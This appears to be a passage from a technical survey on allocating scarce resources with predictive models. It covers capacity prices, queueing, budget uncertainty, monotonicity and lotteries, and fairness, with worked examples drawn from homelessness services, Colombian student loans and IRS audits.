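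Under this procedure, people with the same features join the same queue regardless of when they arrive, which batch ranking cannot guarantee. Tang and colleagues prove that its long-run average outcome matches that of the best policy based on full knowledge of the population, if the estimates converge to the truth as data accumulate. Using past records from Los Angeles, they estimate that the procedure would raise the rate of exits from homelessness by 5.16%, or about 500 more people a year. Because these data did not come from a trial, confounding could have distorted the estimate.

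The agency never hands out more homes than it has, so excess demand turns into waiting. In the simplest model, people and homes arrive at random, and a home that nobody is waiting for goes to another programme. If people join the queue at a fraction ρ of the rate at which homes arrive, the average queue length is

ρ / (1 − ρ).

That is 9 people at 90% of capacity, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. At 100% or more, the queue has no stable average length. An agency that wants short waits therefore has to set its prices high enough to keep demand somewhat below supply.

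Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, limit waiting times directly. They group people with similar estimated benefits into queues, then choose which kinds of help each queue can receive. For the queues to be stable, people eligible only for a given set of resources must arrive more slowly than those resources do. With 30 permanent homes and 50 subsidies a month, for example, fewer than 30 new people a month can be eligible for permanent homes alone, and fewer than 80 can be restricted to homes and subsidies. On records of homeless young people in the United States, the method kept waits as short as plain first come, first served did, and raised the estimated rate of exits from homelessness.

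### Training through the prices

Tang and colleagues fit the outcome models before they calculate any prices, so training does not prioritize accuracy near the cut-off. *Differentiating Through Dual Prices* (Haghi, Salmani and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the models on the estimated value of the decisions they lead to once the prices are included.

Let mₜ(x) be the predicted outcome of option t, μₜ its price and bₜ the share of the population it can serve. "No treatment" is one of the options and has unlimited capacity. The prices solve what optimisers call the dual problem, which is to minimise

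E[maxₜ (mₜ(X) − μₜ)] + Σ μₜbₜ, with no price below zero.

With one treatment, this formula is the same ceiling on total benefit that appeared in the derivation of the cut-off. For the running example with 500 places, it gives 3.0 per applicant at a price of 2, 2.75 at a price of 4 and 2.875 at a price of 5.5. The minimum, 2.75, matches the best achievable total of 2,750 across 1,000 applicants.

The rule "take the option with the highest predicted outcome minus price" changes in jumps, so Haghi and colleagues smooth it into probabilities:

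π̃ₜ(x) = exp((mₜ(x) − μₜ)/T) / Σₛ exp((mₛ(x) − μₛ)/T).

The temperature, T, controls how sharply the probability of treatment falls as the price rises. Suppose T is 0.1 and treatment would improve someone's outcome by 0.5. That person gets the treatment with a probability of 73% at a price of 0.4 and 50% at a price of 0.5.

Each round of training predicts the outcomes, finds the prices, calculates the probabilities and uses past records to estimate the policy's value. It then adjusts the models to raise that value, accounting for how changes in the predictions change the prices. For instance, if the models predict larger benefits for one group, the price rises and some people in other groups lose their places.

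One version of the method guarantees that the policy fits within capacity on average. It finds the prices by minimising a smooth, convex function,

average of T · log Σₜ exp((mₜ − μₜ)/T) + Σ μₜbₜ.

The slope of this function in the price μₜ is the capacity bₜ minus the share of people assigned to t. If that share were above capacity, the slope would be negative, so a higher price would reduce the function and the current price could not be the minimum. At the minimum, every share is therefore at or below capacity, and a share equals capacity whenever its price is above zero. This holds however poor the predictions are.

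The guarantee applies only to the smoothed probabilities on the training sample. In the wider population, the share of people treated can exceed capacity by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The guarantee can also fail if the organisation replaces the probabilities with yes-or-no decisions. For example, if everyone's predicted gain is slightly above the cutoff, the smoothed rule treats just over half of them, while a yes-or-no rule treats them all.

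Haghi and colleagues compared this convex version, and a nonconvex one without the exact guarantee, with fitting first and pricing afterwards. Each test simulated 1,000 people arriving in sequence, and the results are averages over 10 runs. Usage is the demand for the busiest treatment as a percentage of its capacity. The last column compares the nonconvex version's value with that of fitting first.

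| Data | Usage, fitting first | Usage, nonconvex | Usage, convex | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ten treatments | 116% | 99% | 97% | +72% |
| Synthetic, many people near the cut-off | 105% | 60% | 61% | +11% |
| Census records with simulated outcomes | 105% | 99% | 99% | −15% |
| Diabetes patients | 102% | 95% | 95% | +5% |
| HIV drug trial | 99% | 98% | 100% | −1% |
| Online advertising | 90% | 92% | 91% | +16% |

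The fit-first method exceeded capacity on four of the six datasets, while both new versions stayed at or below it on all six. The standard errors for usage were as high as five percentage points, so the smaller overruns may be due to chance. On the data with ten treatments, the nonconvex version cut the average wait from 39.5 periods to 20. The 16% gain on the advertising data was an absolute difference of only 0.006. Haghi and colleagues chose the method's settings on synthetic data, which may have favoured the method on that data.

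The second row shows a different problem. The new methods left about 40% of the capacity unused, even though 30% of the population would benefit and there was room for only 25%. They still delivered more value than fitting first, because they chose people better, but an agency would want to fill the empty places.

Haghi and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the loss of value on the census data. They also note that a simpler method, which holds the prices fixed while updating the models, sometimes does as well when there are few treatments. On the diabetes data it achieved almost the same value with shorter waits, but with ten treatments it achieved only about a quarter of the value. The results on real data depend on the records capturing why people got each treatment. The simulation measures average use of capacity, so it does not show that the policy always stays within capacity.

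The case for training through prices is strongest when several treatments are scarce and waiting is harmful. On the HIV data, the nonconvex version outperformed fitting first once each period of waiting reduced value by 1.8% of the average value of treatment. On the census data, the threshold was 4.2%.

### Leaving room for chance

As noted earlier, a rule that accepts exactly the right number on average overfills about half of all batches. With 1,000 applicants and a target of 20%, the number accepted has a standard deviation of

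√(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 12.6.

An agency with exactly 200 places can aim lower. At 18%, it accepts 180 people on average and exceeds 200 in only about 5% of batches. The price is an average of 20 fewer people accepted than there are places. The margin matters much more for small programmes:

| Applicants | Places | Share to aim for | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 14.5% | 5.5 places (27%) |
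| 1,000 | 200 | 18% | 20 places (10%) |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 19.35% | 65 places (3%) |

Each of these targets keeps the risk of an overrun near 5%, assuming applicants are independent and the agency knows the true share above the cut-off. If a factory closes and 50 similar people apply at once, the number above the cut-off will vary more. The waiting list described earlier can fill the places that the margin leaves empty.

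The margin should also cover the error in the cut-off. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) considers how to choose a constraint in training so that it holds on new data with a chosen probability. If the chosen probability is 95% but the constraint holds with probability 99.9%, the method is too cautious and leaves capacity unused for more certainty than was required.

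### When costs are uncertain too

Cerulli's procedures for spending a budget treat each person's cost as known. An agency that has to estimate costs faces a harder problem, and Sun proves that more data may not solve it. Sun considers two things an agency would want from a method once its sample is large enough:

- The chosen rule almost certainly delivers at least about as much welfare as the best affordable rule.
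- The chosen rule almost certainly stays within budget.

No method can guarantee both across all plausible populations.

Suppose a programme has a budget of $1 million and chooses an income ceiling. Covering everyone with an income up to $20,000 costs exactly $1 million. Extending the ceiling to $30,000 adds nothing to the net cost, because the people added earn more and pay enough extra tax to offset the cost of including them. Beyond $30,000, the net cost rises again. If everyone benefits, the best affordable ceiling is $30,000.

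Suppose the agency picks the best rule whose estimated cost is within the budget. If it estimates the cost at the $30,000 ceiling as $999,000, it raises the ceiling slightly too far and overspends. If it estimates $1,001,000, it has to lower the ceiling below $20,000, which excludes the entire middle group. Each outcome occurs about half the time, however large the sample. A larger sample reduces the overspending, but an estimate that is over budget still excludes the entire middle group.

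The general proof compares this population with a nearby one in which the $30,000 ceiling costs slightly more than the budget. For any sample size, the two populations can be so similar that no method can reliably tell them apart from the data. So a method that reliably chooses $30,000 in the original population will also choose it in the nearby one and overspend, while a method that avoids it in the nearby population will also avoid it in the original and lose welfare.

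Such cases do occur. Sun cites a review of 133 American programmes, 14 of which had a net cost of zero or less. But the result covers only rules without lotteries. In the example, refusing a random 1% of the people below $20,000 would create a margin of $10,000 and still leave room for the middle group. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from having to use a single ceiling.

Sun offers two alternatives. The **tightened rule** considers only policies whose estimated cost is below the budget by a set number of standard errors. As the sample grows, this can hold the risk of overspending to a chosen level, such as 5%, but it may sacrifice a lot of welfare. The **trade-off rule** allows overspending at a price. It maximises

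estimated welfare − λ̄ · max(0, estimated cost − budget),

where λ̄ is the welfare that the agency would give up to avoid one dollar of overspending. In large samples, the rule delivers at least as much welfare as the best affordable policy, and it overspends by no more than the extra welfare divided by λ̄.

Sun compared the methods in 500 simulations based on an Oregon experiment with Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each policy set an income ceiling that could vary with the number of children, and the budget was the cost of the existing policy. The welfare column gives the difference from the best affordable policy, and the last column gives how far the average cost per person was above or below the budget.

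| Method | Over budget | Welfare | Cost against budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget check on estimates | 35.4% of runs | −6% | −$3 |
| Tightened rule | 8% | −60% | −$57 |
| Trade-off rule | 79.6% | +2% | +$105 |

The tightened rule slightly missed its 5% target and lost most of the achievable benefit because the cost estimates were noisy. The trade-off rule usually overspent, but only modestly compared with Medicaid's spending of about $6,000 a year per adult enrollee in Oregon. Sun had set λ̄ so that moving one person from poor or fair health to good health was worth $60,000. With a lower dollar value, the rule would have spent less.

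The choice between the two rules depends on what happens when the money runs out. Sun recommends the tightened rule for financially cautious policymakers and the trade-off rule for those who want to reach as many people as they can. The trade-off rule makes sense only if the agency can borrow or move money between programmes. A ward with 20 beds and nowhere to send a twenty-first patient cannot use it. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of such methods, also points out that the trade-off rule has not been proved to have the best possible worst case.

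### When the applicants change

A cut-off that fits this year's applicants can overfill the programme next year. Rahmattalabi and colleagues assume steady rates of arrival, and suggest optimising the policy again if the rates change. To know when to do that, an agency has to track several quantities separately, because they call for different responses:

- **The number of applicants.** If 1,200 people apply instead of 1,000, a cut-off that accepts 18% lets in 216. The agency should recalculate κ as places divided by expected applicants and raise the cut-off.
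- **The share above the cut-off.** If this changes while the number of applicants is steady, different people are applying. The agency can reset the cut-off or the prices using recent applicants' features.
- **Places or money used per acceptance.** Take-up, length of stay and cost can all change while the scores stay the same. Resetting the cut-off by score alone will not correct this, so the agency has to estimate them again.
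- **Benefit per place.** A programme can be exactly full and do less good than before. Counting places cannot reveal this. It takes outcome data, ideally with a small randomised comparison among people near the cut-off.

A single batch reliably reveals only large changes. With 1,000 applicants and a target of 18%, the number of acceptances will almost always be between 144 and 216 if nothing has changed, so a number outside that range deserves an immediate check. If the true share rises to 19%, each batch will average only about 10 extra acceptances, which is less than one standard deviation. Over 12 batches, the expected excess is about 120, nearly three standard deviations of the total. The agency should keep a running total as well as check each batch.

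It can also correct the cut-off automatically, raising it a little after a batch that used too many places and lowering it a little after one that used too few. This is the multiplier update from training, applied to live decisions. The steps should be small, because large corrections would mostly follow chance variation between batches and give similar applicants different answers from month to month.

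If the ranking itself is out of date, the agency has to retrain the model. Goh and colleagues suggest limiting "churn", the share of people for whom the new model's decision differs from the old one's. The agency can measure churn, like the acceptance rate, without labels, so it can constrain churn in training using recent applicants. If churn is low, the agency also needs fewer labelled cases to test the new model. Suppose the old model is right 70% of the time and the new one 75%. If they disagree on 5% of people, and the new model is right each time, about a dozen labelled cases of disagreement are enough to show that it is better. If they disagree on 55%, the agency needs closer to 1,000.

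## Imposing both limits at once

With unlimited places, requiring monotonicity does not change the best rule in the running example, because that rule accepts everyone and is therefore monotone. With 500 places, the agency has to refuse half the applicants, so the best rule then depends on the fact that people at need level 3 gain less than people at level 2.

### The running example with 500 places

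The benefits at need levels 1 to 4 are 2, 5, 3 and 6, and each level has 250 applicants.

| Who gets the places | Chance at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Monotone? | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 4 and 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | No | 2,750 |
| Level 4, then a lottery between levels 2 and 3 | 0, ½, ½, 1 | Yes | 2,500 |
| Lottery among levels 2, 3 and 4 | 0, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | Yes | 2,333 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Yes | 2,250 |
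| Lottery among everyone | ½, ½, ½, ½ | Yes | 2,000 |

If the agency has to accept or refuse each level as a whole, its best possible result is 2,250, so monotonicity lowers the best result by 500 units. A lottery between levels 2 and 3 recovers half of that loss.

The agency can find this rule by fitting isotonic regression to the benefits, which pools the 5 and the 3 and gives 2, 4, 4, 6. It then sets the cut-off at a pooled benefit of 4, accepts everyone at level 4, and draws lots for the other 250 places among the 500 people whose pooled benefit is 4. The total benefit is 250 × 6 + 250 × 4 = 2,500.

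No monotone rule can do better. For any rule π, replacing the true benefits at levels 2 and 3 with the pooled ones changes the total, per 250 applicants, by

4π(2) + 4π(3) − 5π(2) − 3π(3) = π(3) − π(2).

Under a monotone rule this difference is never negative, so the total calculated from the pooled benefits is never below the true total. With the pooled benefits, 500 places can deliver at most 2,500, so no monotone rule can deliver more. The lottery gives levels 2 and 3 the same chance, so the difference is zero and the lottery delivers the full 2,500.

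Economists call this "ironing". *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) credits the technique to Roger Myerson and explains that it works because, when everyone in a range has the same chance, each of them is in effect the average person in that range. *Dynamic Rental Games with Stagewise Individual Rationality* (2025) proves more generally that a monotone rule that is best for the ironed values is also best among monotone rules for the original values. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) describes such rules as refusing one range of people, giving everyone within certain other ranges the same chance, and accepting everyone in the top range.

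If people differ in cost, the agency should pool the ratio of benefit to cost, weighting each person by their cost. Suppose level 2 has a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1 per person, and level 3 has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 3. Their ratios are 5 and 1, and the pooled ratio is (5 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 2.

Software that breaks ties automatically can produce the wrong solution. Breaking ties by the original benefit estimate gives all the remaining places to level 2, which violates monotonicity. Breaking them by need gives all those places to level 3, which lowers the total to 2,250.

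### How the loss depends on capacity

Scarcity makes monotonicity costly in the example only when the places run out among the people whose benefits the agency had to pool.

| Places | Best total without monotonicity | Best monotone total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 375 | 2,125 | 2,000 | 125 |
| 500 | 2,750 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 625 | 3,125 | 3,000 | 125 |
| 750 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 0 |
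| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

Monotonicity also changes how many places are worth funding. Without it, the value of one more place drops from 5 to 3 at 500 places, whereas with it every place between 250 and 750 adds 4. If a place costs the equivalent of 3.5 units, the agency should fund 500 places without the monotonicity requirement and 750 with it.

### Objections to lotteries

A lottery makes applicants' chances monotone in need, but the results may not be. In the example, about 125 people at level 2 win places while about 125 needier people at level 3 lose. The agency can still give everyone a random number before looking at their need, rank people by pooled benefit, and use the numbers to break ties. It can then promise each applicant that, with the numbers fixed, being needier would not have turned a win into a loss.

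Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, reply to the objection that a lottery is arbitrary with an argument from the philosopher John Broome. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them without a draw overrides the other's claim. Broome also thinks it implausible that a patient with an only slightly weaker claim should have no chance, and he proposes a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds.

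The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce a grossly unfair result. In Jain and colleagues' version, one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a kidney and the other a 1% chance, yet the second might win. They agree, and suggest granting the strongest claims outright and drawing lots only near the cut-off. The best rule in the running example has this form, since level 4 is certain of a place and level 1 has no chance.

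Such lotteries may reduce accuracy only slightly when predictions are weak. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records to select the quarter of unemployed people most likely to stay out of work for a year. Choosing the people with the highest predictions was right about 63% of the time. When they allocated half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off, accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. They also argue that lotteries help when many organisations use the same model, because otherwise all of them may reject the same people. But they would not use a lottery in criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a separate judgement and is not competing with the others.

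Dutch medical schools used a monotone lottery for years. *How Different Medical School Selection Processes Call upon Different Personality Characteristics* describes the system around 2010, when about 8,500 people a year applied for 2,780 places. Applicants with a school average of at least 8 out of 10 got in automatically. Schools filled some places through their own selection procedures and the rest through a lottery that gave applicants with higher grades better odds. According to *Lessons learned from 15 years of non‐grades‐based selection for medical school*, the national lottery ended with the 2017–2018 academic year.

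*Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* (Wouters, Croiset and colleagues, 2018) reports a calculation in which selection raised the share of successful students from 81.3% to 83.1%, or about six more students per school. The studies it reviews had mixed results on whether selected students did better than lottery winners, but students with automatic entry consistently did best. The small difference may not carry over to other countries, because Dutch applicants had already completed a demanding school programme.

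Applicants tend to dislike lotteries. Wouters and colleagues note that a lottery gives applicants no way to improve their chances, although losing one probably hurts less than a personal rejection. *Inequality of opportunity in selection procedures limits diversity in higher education* cites interviews in which no group of Dutch applicants preferred a lottery, weighted or not. It also notes that a lottery cannot correct an applicant pool that is already mostly well-off.

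However, *Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education* reports that inequality of opportunity grew as the Netherlands moved from lotteries to selection. Under full selection, applicants from the wealthiest tenth of households had 1.28 times the odds of admission, which would raise a 40% chance to about 46%.

### Monotonicity when applicants compete

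When an organisation ranks a batch by a monotone score and accepts the top k, improving one person's record never hurts their chances as long as everyone else's record stays the same, because it can't move them down the list. But if the improvement moves them into the top k, it pushes someone else out. If everyone's score rises by five points, the cut-off also rises by five points and the same people get in.

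An applicant can also be accepted in one batch and refused in another with the same record. If there are two places, an applicant who scores 60 gets one against scores of 70, 50 and 40, but not against 80, 75 and 40. The organisation can therefore promise applicants that a better record would not have hurt them in their own batch, but not that everyone accepted this year has a better record than everyone refused last year.

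Even the guarantee for a single batch can fail if a person's score depends on who else is in the batch. Many organisations standardise each input by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Suppose three people compete for one place, and each person's score is the sum of their standardised test and interview marks.

| | Test | Interview | Score | Score if Ana's test mark were 50 |
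|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 0 | **0.16** | 0.32 |
| Ben | 0 | 30 | 0.11 | **0.41** |
| Cara | 10 | 10 | −0.27 | −0.73 |

Ana wins with a test mark of 20, but she would lose to Ben if her mark were 50. Her higher mark would widen the spread of test marks, so Ben's zero would count less against him. The organisation can avoid this by standardising marks against a fixed reference population. For the same reason, it should not refit the model or recalculate pooled benefits on the batch it is judging.

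### Student aid in Colombia

Since 2002, Colombia's ACCES programme has offered subsidised loans to students from poor families. Eligibility depends on a student's rank in the national school-leaving exam, where 1 is the best and 1,000 the worst. In 2010 each department, or region, had its own cut-off, ranging from 559 in the capital district to 828 in Magdalena. In *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2026) looked for cut-offs that would get more students into higher education. They used data on 11,635 applicants from 23 departments, of whom 8,971 were eligible.

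Students below a department's cut-off were not eligible there, so the data do not show how they would have responded to eligibility. Zhang and colleagues use evidence from more lenient departments. Suppose that eligible students at the strict department's cut-off enrol at a rate 5 points higher than eligible students of the same rank in a lenient department. Five ranks lower, eligible students in the lenient department enrol at a rate of 78%. If the gap between the departments can change by at most half a point per rank, the rate in the strict department would be at least 78 + 5 − 2.5 = 80.5%. Zhang and colleagues choose the cut-offs that give the best worst-case outcome under limits of this kind.

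The method's main assumptions are that the gaps between departments change no faster than the chosen limits, that each department has students throughout the range of cut-offs, and that changing a cut-off affects students only by changing who is eligible. If these hold, the policy with the best worst-case outcome cannot lower overall enrolment in the population, because keeping the existing cut-offs is always an option. With a finite sample, estimation error can still make the learned policy slightly worse than the existing cut-offs.

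| Cut-offs | Eligible | Enrolment rate (lower bound if changed) | Extra enrolments, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 8,971 | 79.44% | – |
| Free to change | 9,260 | 80.14% | 82 |
| No more people eligible than before | 8,971 | 79.74% | 34 |
| Same order of departments | 9,300 | 80.01% | 67 |

All of these rules are monotone in exam rank within each department. The rule in the last row also satisfies a second kind of monotonicity: no department can become more lenient than one that was previously at least as lenient. This policy makes 329 more people eligible, compared with 289 when the cut-offs can change freely, but its guaranteed gain is smaller.

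The capacity-neutral policy moves only 49 places between departments, raising eligibility in eight and lowering it in eleven. Some of the largest cuts are in Sucre and Putumayo, where few people go on to higher education, so a national gain can come with losses in poorly served regions. But Cauca, which also has low higher-education coverage, gains the most places.

Zhang and colleagues imposed the capacity and ordering limits separately, so their results do not show how much would be lost by imposing both at once. Their methods could be combined by taking the departments in order and storing, for each one, the best result for every possible cut-off and every number of places used so far. With 23 departments, 270 cut-offs and 8,971 places, that is about 56 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

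The guaranteed gains are small, at 0.3 percentage points for the capacity-neutral policy, and the estimates have no confidence intervals. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the limits on the gaps from the same data, and their guarantee does not account for this. When they allowed the gaps to change up to four times as fast, the gain from freely chosen cut-offs shrank gradually.

### Tax audits in the United States

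The form of the capacity limit can determine how much is lost by requiring monotonicity. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) studies which taxpayers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) should audit. Being selected is a burden, and the monotonicity condition is that the average audit rate must never fall from one tenth of the income distribution to the next higher one. This is weaker than the usual definition, which applies to individual records. One reason for the condition is that, in 71,900 randomly chosen audits from 2010 to 2014, richer taxpayers were more likely to have understated what they owed.

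Black and colleagues first fixed the number of audits at 0.644% of taxpayers. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether someone had understated their tax by more than $200. Auditing the people with the highest predicted probabilities concentrated audits on low-to-middle and middle incomes and included no one in the top fifth. Adding the monotonicity condition lowered revenue only from $3.05 billion to $3 billion a year. The solution gave the fourth tenth of the income distribution and every higher tenth the same audit rate, much as the lottery in the running example gives levels 2 and 3 the same chance.

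Changing the prediction target had a much larger effect. When the model predicted how much tax was missing (regression) instead of whether any substantial amount was missing (classification), audit rates rose almost steadily with income, even without a constraint. Revenue rose to $10.2 billion, but the share of audits that found nothing substantial also rose, from 3.5% to 23.3%, because the model selected tax returns where errors were less likely but larger.

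But these audits were much more expensive. The IRS often audits poorer taxpayers by mail and richer ones in person, and auditing someone in the top tenth could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind of audit. Black and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed number of audits with a budget of $125 million, their estimate of average spending. The table shows annual revenue.

| Limit | Order of selection | Classification | Regression |
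|---|---|---|---|
| Number of audits | Highest prediction first | $3.05bn | $10.2bn |
| $125m budget | Highest prediction first | $3.7bn | $2.2bn |
| $125m budget | Highest prediction per dollar of cost first | $19.0bn | $21.1bn |

When the budget is in dollars, choosing the largest predicted amounts spends it all on a few expensive audits. Ranking by return per dollar brings in far more, but then both models select low-income taxpayers almost exclusively. Regression made the audit rate nearly monotone only when the limit was on the number of audits.

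Requiring monotonicity under a budget could greatly reduce the revenue that audits recover. Suppose auditing each of 1,000 poorer taxpayers costs $10 and recovers $500, while auditing each of 1,000 richer ones costs $400 and recovers $4,000. With a limit of 100 audits, the best choice is to audit only richer people, which is already monotone. With a budget of $10,000 instead, the best choice is to audit all the poorer people, which recovers $500,000. If richer people's audit rate must be at least as high as poorer people's, the same budget covers only about 24 audits in each group and recovers about $110,000.

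The costs partly reflect policy. Postal audits are cheap partly because the IRS treats a failure to reply as an admission. One study cited by Black and colleagues found that up to 75% of the postal audits of a tax credit for low earners ended against the taxpayer because of missing or insufficient replies or undeliverable mail. Black and colleagues' cost figures also leave out the time and stress that audits impose on taxpayers. They did not have access to the IRS's actual models, so their results do not prove why the IRS audits the people it does.

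### When applicants respond to the cut-off

The Colombian study assumes students do not change their behaviour when a cut-off moves. But applicants who know the rule may study harder or pay for coaching, and if places are limited, their higher scores raise the cut-off for everyone else. Suppose one place is available. Ana scores 70 and would gain 10 from the place, while Ben scores 65 and would gain 4. A rule fitted to these records picks Ana. If Ben can afford coaching that adds 10 points to his score and Ana can't, Ben gets in next year with 75, and the benefit falls from 10 to 4.

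Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, model this process for a college that admits a fixed share of applicants each year:

1. The college announces weights β for test scores and grades and keeps them fixed.
2. Applicants see last year's cut-off. Each chooses how far to improve their record, weighing a better chance of admission against the cost of the effort. Costs differ between people, and luck also affects the final marks.
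3. The college scores the new records and sets the cut-off so that the right share gets in.
4. Next year's applicants respond to the new cut-off.

The process is in equilibrium when applicants' responses to a cut-off produce the same cut-off again. Suppose each year's cut-off equals 40 plus 0.4 times the previous one. A cut-off that starts at 60 rises to 64, 65.6 and 66.2 over the next three years, and eventually settles at about 66.7.

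Luck helps stabilise the cut-off. Without it, applicants make just enough effort to reach last year's cut-off, or give up if it is too far away, so a small rise can make many people stop trying at once, and the cut-off may never settle. If acceptance is worth 1 unit and α measures how steeply the cost of effort increases, Sahoo and Wager prove that there is exactly one equilibrium when the variance of luck is above about 0.24/α. When the variance is above twice that level, the cut-off converges to this equilibrium in a very large population. With a finite number of applicants, it keeps fluctuating slightly around the equilibrium. A lottery whose odds rise gradually with the score should help in a similar way, because it also makes acceptance less sensitive to small differences in score.

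To choose the weights, the college needs to know how a small change in them affects the equilibrium. Let V be the average outcome, s the cut-off that applicants respond to and r the cut-off that the college applies. In equilibrium the two are equal, and

dV/dβ = ∂V/∂β + (∂V/∂s + ∂V/∂r) · ds/dβ.

The first term is the direct effect of the weights at a fixed cut-off, including the effort they encourage. The rest is the effect of the cut-off moving. Sahoo and Wager estimate both parts by making small random changes to each applicant's weights and cut-off and measuring how the outcomes change.

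The method was tested in a simulation based on 14,915 American students, with places for 30% of applicants. In the simulation, everyone could raise their test scores with little effort, but raising grades took a lot of effort, especially for poorer students. One comparison method estimated benefits in a randomised trial, where applicants had no reason to make an effort, and then accepted the top 30%. Another allowed for effort but ignored the movement of the cut-off. The scales differ between rows, and higher values are better.

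| Goal | Ignores effort | Ignores the moving cut-off | Allows for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months enrolled after school | 4.02 | 5.10 | 5.95 |
| Academic ability of those admitted | 2.68 | 2.65 | 2.77 |
| Places for poorer students | 1.63 | 1.71 | 2.71 |

Allowing for both improved the first result by 48% and the third by 66% over the rule that ignored effort. The gain in academic ability was only about 3%.

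In the simulation, the best rule for reaching poorer students gave grades a negative weight, because good grades were partly a sign of wealth. A student could therefore lose a place by getting better grades. A monotonicity constraint would prevent this, but the college would then reach fewer poorer students unless it could use their background directly.

The size of these gains depends on the assumed costs of effort, and the simulation represented the students with just eight types. The model also assumes that the benefit of admission is fixed, so studying harder changes who gets in but not how much they gain from college. The learning procedure took 50 rounds, each with a million simulated applicants. A real college could not change its rule that often, and would have to justify telling applicants that it was scoring them by different weights.

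## Fairness between and within groups when places are limited

The college in Sahoo and Wager's simulation could rank poorer and richer students separately and set a lower cut-off for the poorer ones, instead of giving good grades a negative weight. When places are fixed, equalising the two groups' acceptance rates means that each extra student admitted from one group displaces a student from the other. A college with unlimited places could raise one group's rate without lowering the other's.

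### Separate cut-offs with a fixed total

Suppose group 1 makes up a share p₁ of applicants and group 2 a share p₂, and statistical parity requires both acceptance rates to equal κ. As in the derivation of the single cut-off, put a price λ on capacity. Then add a second price, μ, on the gap between the two rates. The agency maximises

E[πτ] − λ(E[π] − κ) − μ(E[π | group 1] − E[π | group 2]).

One more acceptance raises a small group's rate by more than a large group's, so the second price counts μ/p₁ against each acceptance in group 1 and μ/p₂ in favour of each one in group 2. The best rule accepts people whose benefit is above their own group's cut-off:

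t₁ = λ + μ/p₁ and t₂ = λ − μ/p₂.

The agency can skip the prices, rank each group separately and accept the top κ of each. Equal opportunity also leads to separate cut-offs if the benefit of accepting someone is their chance of being qualified. More generally, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018, later revised) proves that an agency with several goals needs to consider only rules with a separate cut-off for each group, provided that the goals agree on who is worth accepting at all and on the order of people within each group.

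Take 1,000 applicants for 300 places.

| Benefit | Group A (600 people) | Group B (400 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 180 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 360 | 280 |

A single cut-off of 5.5 accepts 240 people from group A (40%) and 60 from group B (15%). Parity requires accepting 30% of each group, or 180 and 120 people. The agency can achieve this with a cut-off of 7 for group A and 4 for group B. Sixty people in group A who would each gain 6 lose their places to 60 people in group B who would each gain 5. Nobody else's decision changes. Group A's total benefit falls by 360 and group B's rises by 300, so parity reduces the overall benefit by 60 units, from 2,280 to 2,220.

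Parity also changes the value of extra capacity. Without parity, ten more places would all go to people in group B who gain 5 each, adding 50 units. With parity, six must go to group A, where the next people gain 6 each, and four to group B, where the next people gain only 2 each, for a total of 44 units.

One argument for parity is that the estimates may be biased against one group. If the agency has underestimated the benefit to those 60 people in group B by more than 1 unit each, the swap increases the total benefit. Another argument is that people may not trust or use a system that gives their group few places, even if the reasons are good.

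Equal access does not guarantee equal results. In Los Angeles, different racial groups received housing at equal rates, but Black residents who received permanent supportive housing returned to homelessness more often than other recipients. Tang and colleagues extended their queueing method so that it can equalise either allocations or outcomes, by adjusting the penalty it places on assigning each kind of housing to each group. They estimate that either kind of parity by race would reduce the overall benefit very little. The method enforces parity on past records, and their experiments suggest that it can also reduce gaps among new applicants.

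### When the rule cannot use group membership

Separate cut-offs require the agency to know each applicant's group and act on it. If the agency could use only the benefit, it could still accept 30% of each group in the example by accepting people who gain 8 or 5 and refusing those who gain 6, since everyone who gains 6 is in group A. But then someone can lose a place because their benefit is higher. A parity penalty led Cole and Williamson's simulated admissions model, described earlier, to learn the same kind of reversal.

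If the agency also requires that a higher benefit never count against anyone, the only rule that fills the places and satisfies parity is a lottery among all 1,000 applicants. For every benefit level above the lowest, a larger share of group A than of group B reaches it, so any preference for people with higher benefits favours group A.

| Rule | Accepted from A and B | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Total |
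|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, no parity | 240 and 60 | 1,800 | 480 | 2,280 |
| Parity with separate cut-offs | 180 and 120 | 1,440 | 780 | 2,220 |
| Parity by lottery | 180 and 120 | 756 | 402 | 1,158 |

The lottery leaves both groups worse off than they were without parity. Group B gets twice as many places, but most of them go to people who gain little.

The law often determines which of these rules an organisation can use. In the United States, the Equal Protection Clause limits how public agencies can use race or sex in decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, although colleges may still consider economic background or region. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits private employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. Lenders face the restrictions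 in Regulation B described earlier. A separate cut-off for applicants from poor districts is therefore much easier to defend than one for a racial group.

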